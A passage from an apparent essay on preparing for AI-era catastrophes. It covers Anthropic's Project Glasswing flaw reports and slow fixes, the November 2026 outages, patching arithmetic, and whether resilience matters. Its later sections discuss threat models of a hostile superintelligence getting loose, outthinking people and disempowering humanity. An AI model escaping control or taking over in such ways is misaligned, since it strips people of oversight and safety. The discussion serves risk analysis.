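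Repairs were much slower than discoveries. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and some fixes go unannounced, but also that several maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticised the company for withholding details and expecting outsiders to trust it.

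The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record again in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's figures.

| Project Glasswing on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public record | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
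| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The last figure understates what the programme achieved, because it apparently omits fixes that partners made to their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 open-source flaws, or about 12%. By either count, most of the reported open-source flaws had no confirmed fix after more than half a year.

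Speeding up one step of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If finding a flaw and fixing it used to take equal time, finding it ten times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Glasswing would probably have protected more people if Anthropic and its partners had paid for many more maintainers from the start. The delay in fixing these flaws has not yet led to a wave of attacks through them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) links 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and reports that attackers are known to have used two of them.

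### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of November, large American organisations suffered a series of failures within about a week. Nobody has found a common cause. Investigators and the organisations gave separate explanations.

| Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other services | A problem during an earlier network upgrade |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights could not depart anywhere in the country for four and a half hours | New fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
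| JPMorgan Chase | Some banking services | A software bug |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its internal top-secret network | Maintenance, including urgent security patches |

Mother Jones notes that only the NSA's failure has been publicly linked to AI. According to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Researchers had used AI to discover the flaw in October. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance, and Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI.

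Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that Clayton also described a wider rush to upgrade old systems, but told Congress there was no indication that the events were related. Both statements can be true, since organisations can rush to upgrade for the same reason and still have unrelated failures.

Experts accepted this explanation to different degrees. In WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was fairly confident that hurried repairs were the main cause, while Vasant Dhar of New York University said that nobody had fully explained anything. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent was very unlikely but could not rule it out, and another expert called pure coincidence statistically improbable.

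Whether six failures in a week are suspicious depends on how many are normal. If independent failures of this size happen once a week on average, the chance of six or more is 0.06% in any given week and about 3% in at least one week of a year. If they happen twice a week on average, the chances are 1.7% and 58%. Journalists also report small failures more readily after a large one, which makes a cluster look bigger.

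The NSA case shows that defensive work can cause the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. Suppose a hurried patch has a 1% chance of breaking a system. If 500 organisations install it in one week, about five will fail together and compete for the same specialists. If they install it over ten weeks, just as many will fail, but usually one at a time. Testing the patch on a few machines first would reduce the number of failures. Both measures leave some systems open to attack for longer, so operators should still hurry when attackers are already using a flaw.

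Chris Krebs, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, expected the repairs to take a couple of years, according to Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026). That leaves time to restore some of the expertise organisations have lost. According to the Cyprus Mail article, layoffs preceded several of the outages, although no evidence shows that the layoffs caused them.

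Recovery went better than prevention. The NSA said its most important work continued, and the FAA could keep passengers safe by grounding aircraft. Hospitals and power grids can't safely stop for an afternoon, so they need backups that run while the main system is down.

### Dangers that preparation does not cover

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, opposes prioritizing resilience. Krueger (2026) thinks that AI may well wipe out humanity, either suddenly or through gradual disempowerment, which would make all other efforts at resilience meaningless. He wants an international ban on more powerful AI.

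He is right about the last layer of defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "agency risk" for the danger from someone or something trying to reach everybody. Unlike a virus, a hostile superintelligence could anticipate a refuge and search for it. In their formula, g and e would both be close to 100%, so the chance of extinction would be almost the same as c, the chance that such a system gets loose. Nearly all the money spent on this danger should therefore go to prevention.

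Other dangers leave more room for response and recovery.

| Danger | How preparation helps | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and faulty updates | Backups and paper procedures keep services running | Guarantee that vital services won't fail together |
| Engineered pandemic | Early detection, protective equipment and vaccines slow the spread | Stop every pathogen if attackers release several |
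| Nuclear war | Food stores and repair plans help survivors | Save the people in the cities under attack |
| Mass unemployment | Insurance and retraining protect incomes | Restore workers' bargaining power |
| Seizure of power | Independent courts and soldiers can resist an attempt | Free people once the regime is locked in |
| Gradual disempowerment | Laws can reserve important decisions for people | Provide a clear moment at which to respond |
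| Hostile superintelligence | Secure networks may slow an early, weaker system | Protect people from a system that outthinks them |

Krueger's conclusion would follow if extinction were certain. Suppose instead that a fatal takeover has a 50% chance of happening, and that other dangers carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it doesn't. Humanity then has a 40% chance of avoiding both. Preparation that halved the risk from the other dangers would raise this to 45%. Without the takeover risk, the same preparation would have raised the chance from 80% to 90%, so the threat of takeover only halves the value of preparing.

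Preparation can also help prevention indirectly, because making it safer to wait leaves more time for alignment research. A ban like the one Krueger wants would require the world to stay stable for many years, and governments would find it harder to enforce during a blackout or an epidemic.

### Whether preparing weakens prevention

People who feel protected may take more risks. During the Cold War, critics of fallout shelters feared that the shelters would make nuclear war seem survivable and make leaders less careful to avoid it. An AI company could similarly point to stronger cyber defences as a reason to release a model sooner, and voters might lose interest in a treaty once their government announced a resilience programme.

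If preparation makes people less cautious, the loss of caution would have to be large to do net harm where preparation covers the danger well. For example, if better response and recovery halve the damage from a catastrophe, the chance of one starting would have to double to bring the total risk back to its earlier level. For dangers that preparation doesn't cover, any loss of caution only adds risk. Suppose that a pandemic and a takeover by a hostile superintelligence each carry a 10% damage-weighted risk. Better preparation halves the damage from a pandemic, but complacency makes both catastrophes 50% more likely to start. The pandemic risk falls to 7.5% and the takeover risk rises to 15%, so the total rises from 20% to 22.5%.

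The effect could also go the other way. An exercise that simulates a city running out of clean water after three days may persuade the city council to spend more on prevention. The thousands of flaws that Mythos found gave software companies a reason to take AI attacks seriously. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for AI.

Governments can reduce the danger of complacency by publishing what each measure does not cover and by refusing to relax unrelated limits because of it. A stockpile of masks, for example, is a reason to worry less about a pandemic, but it has no bearing on whether a new AI model will obey its developers.
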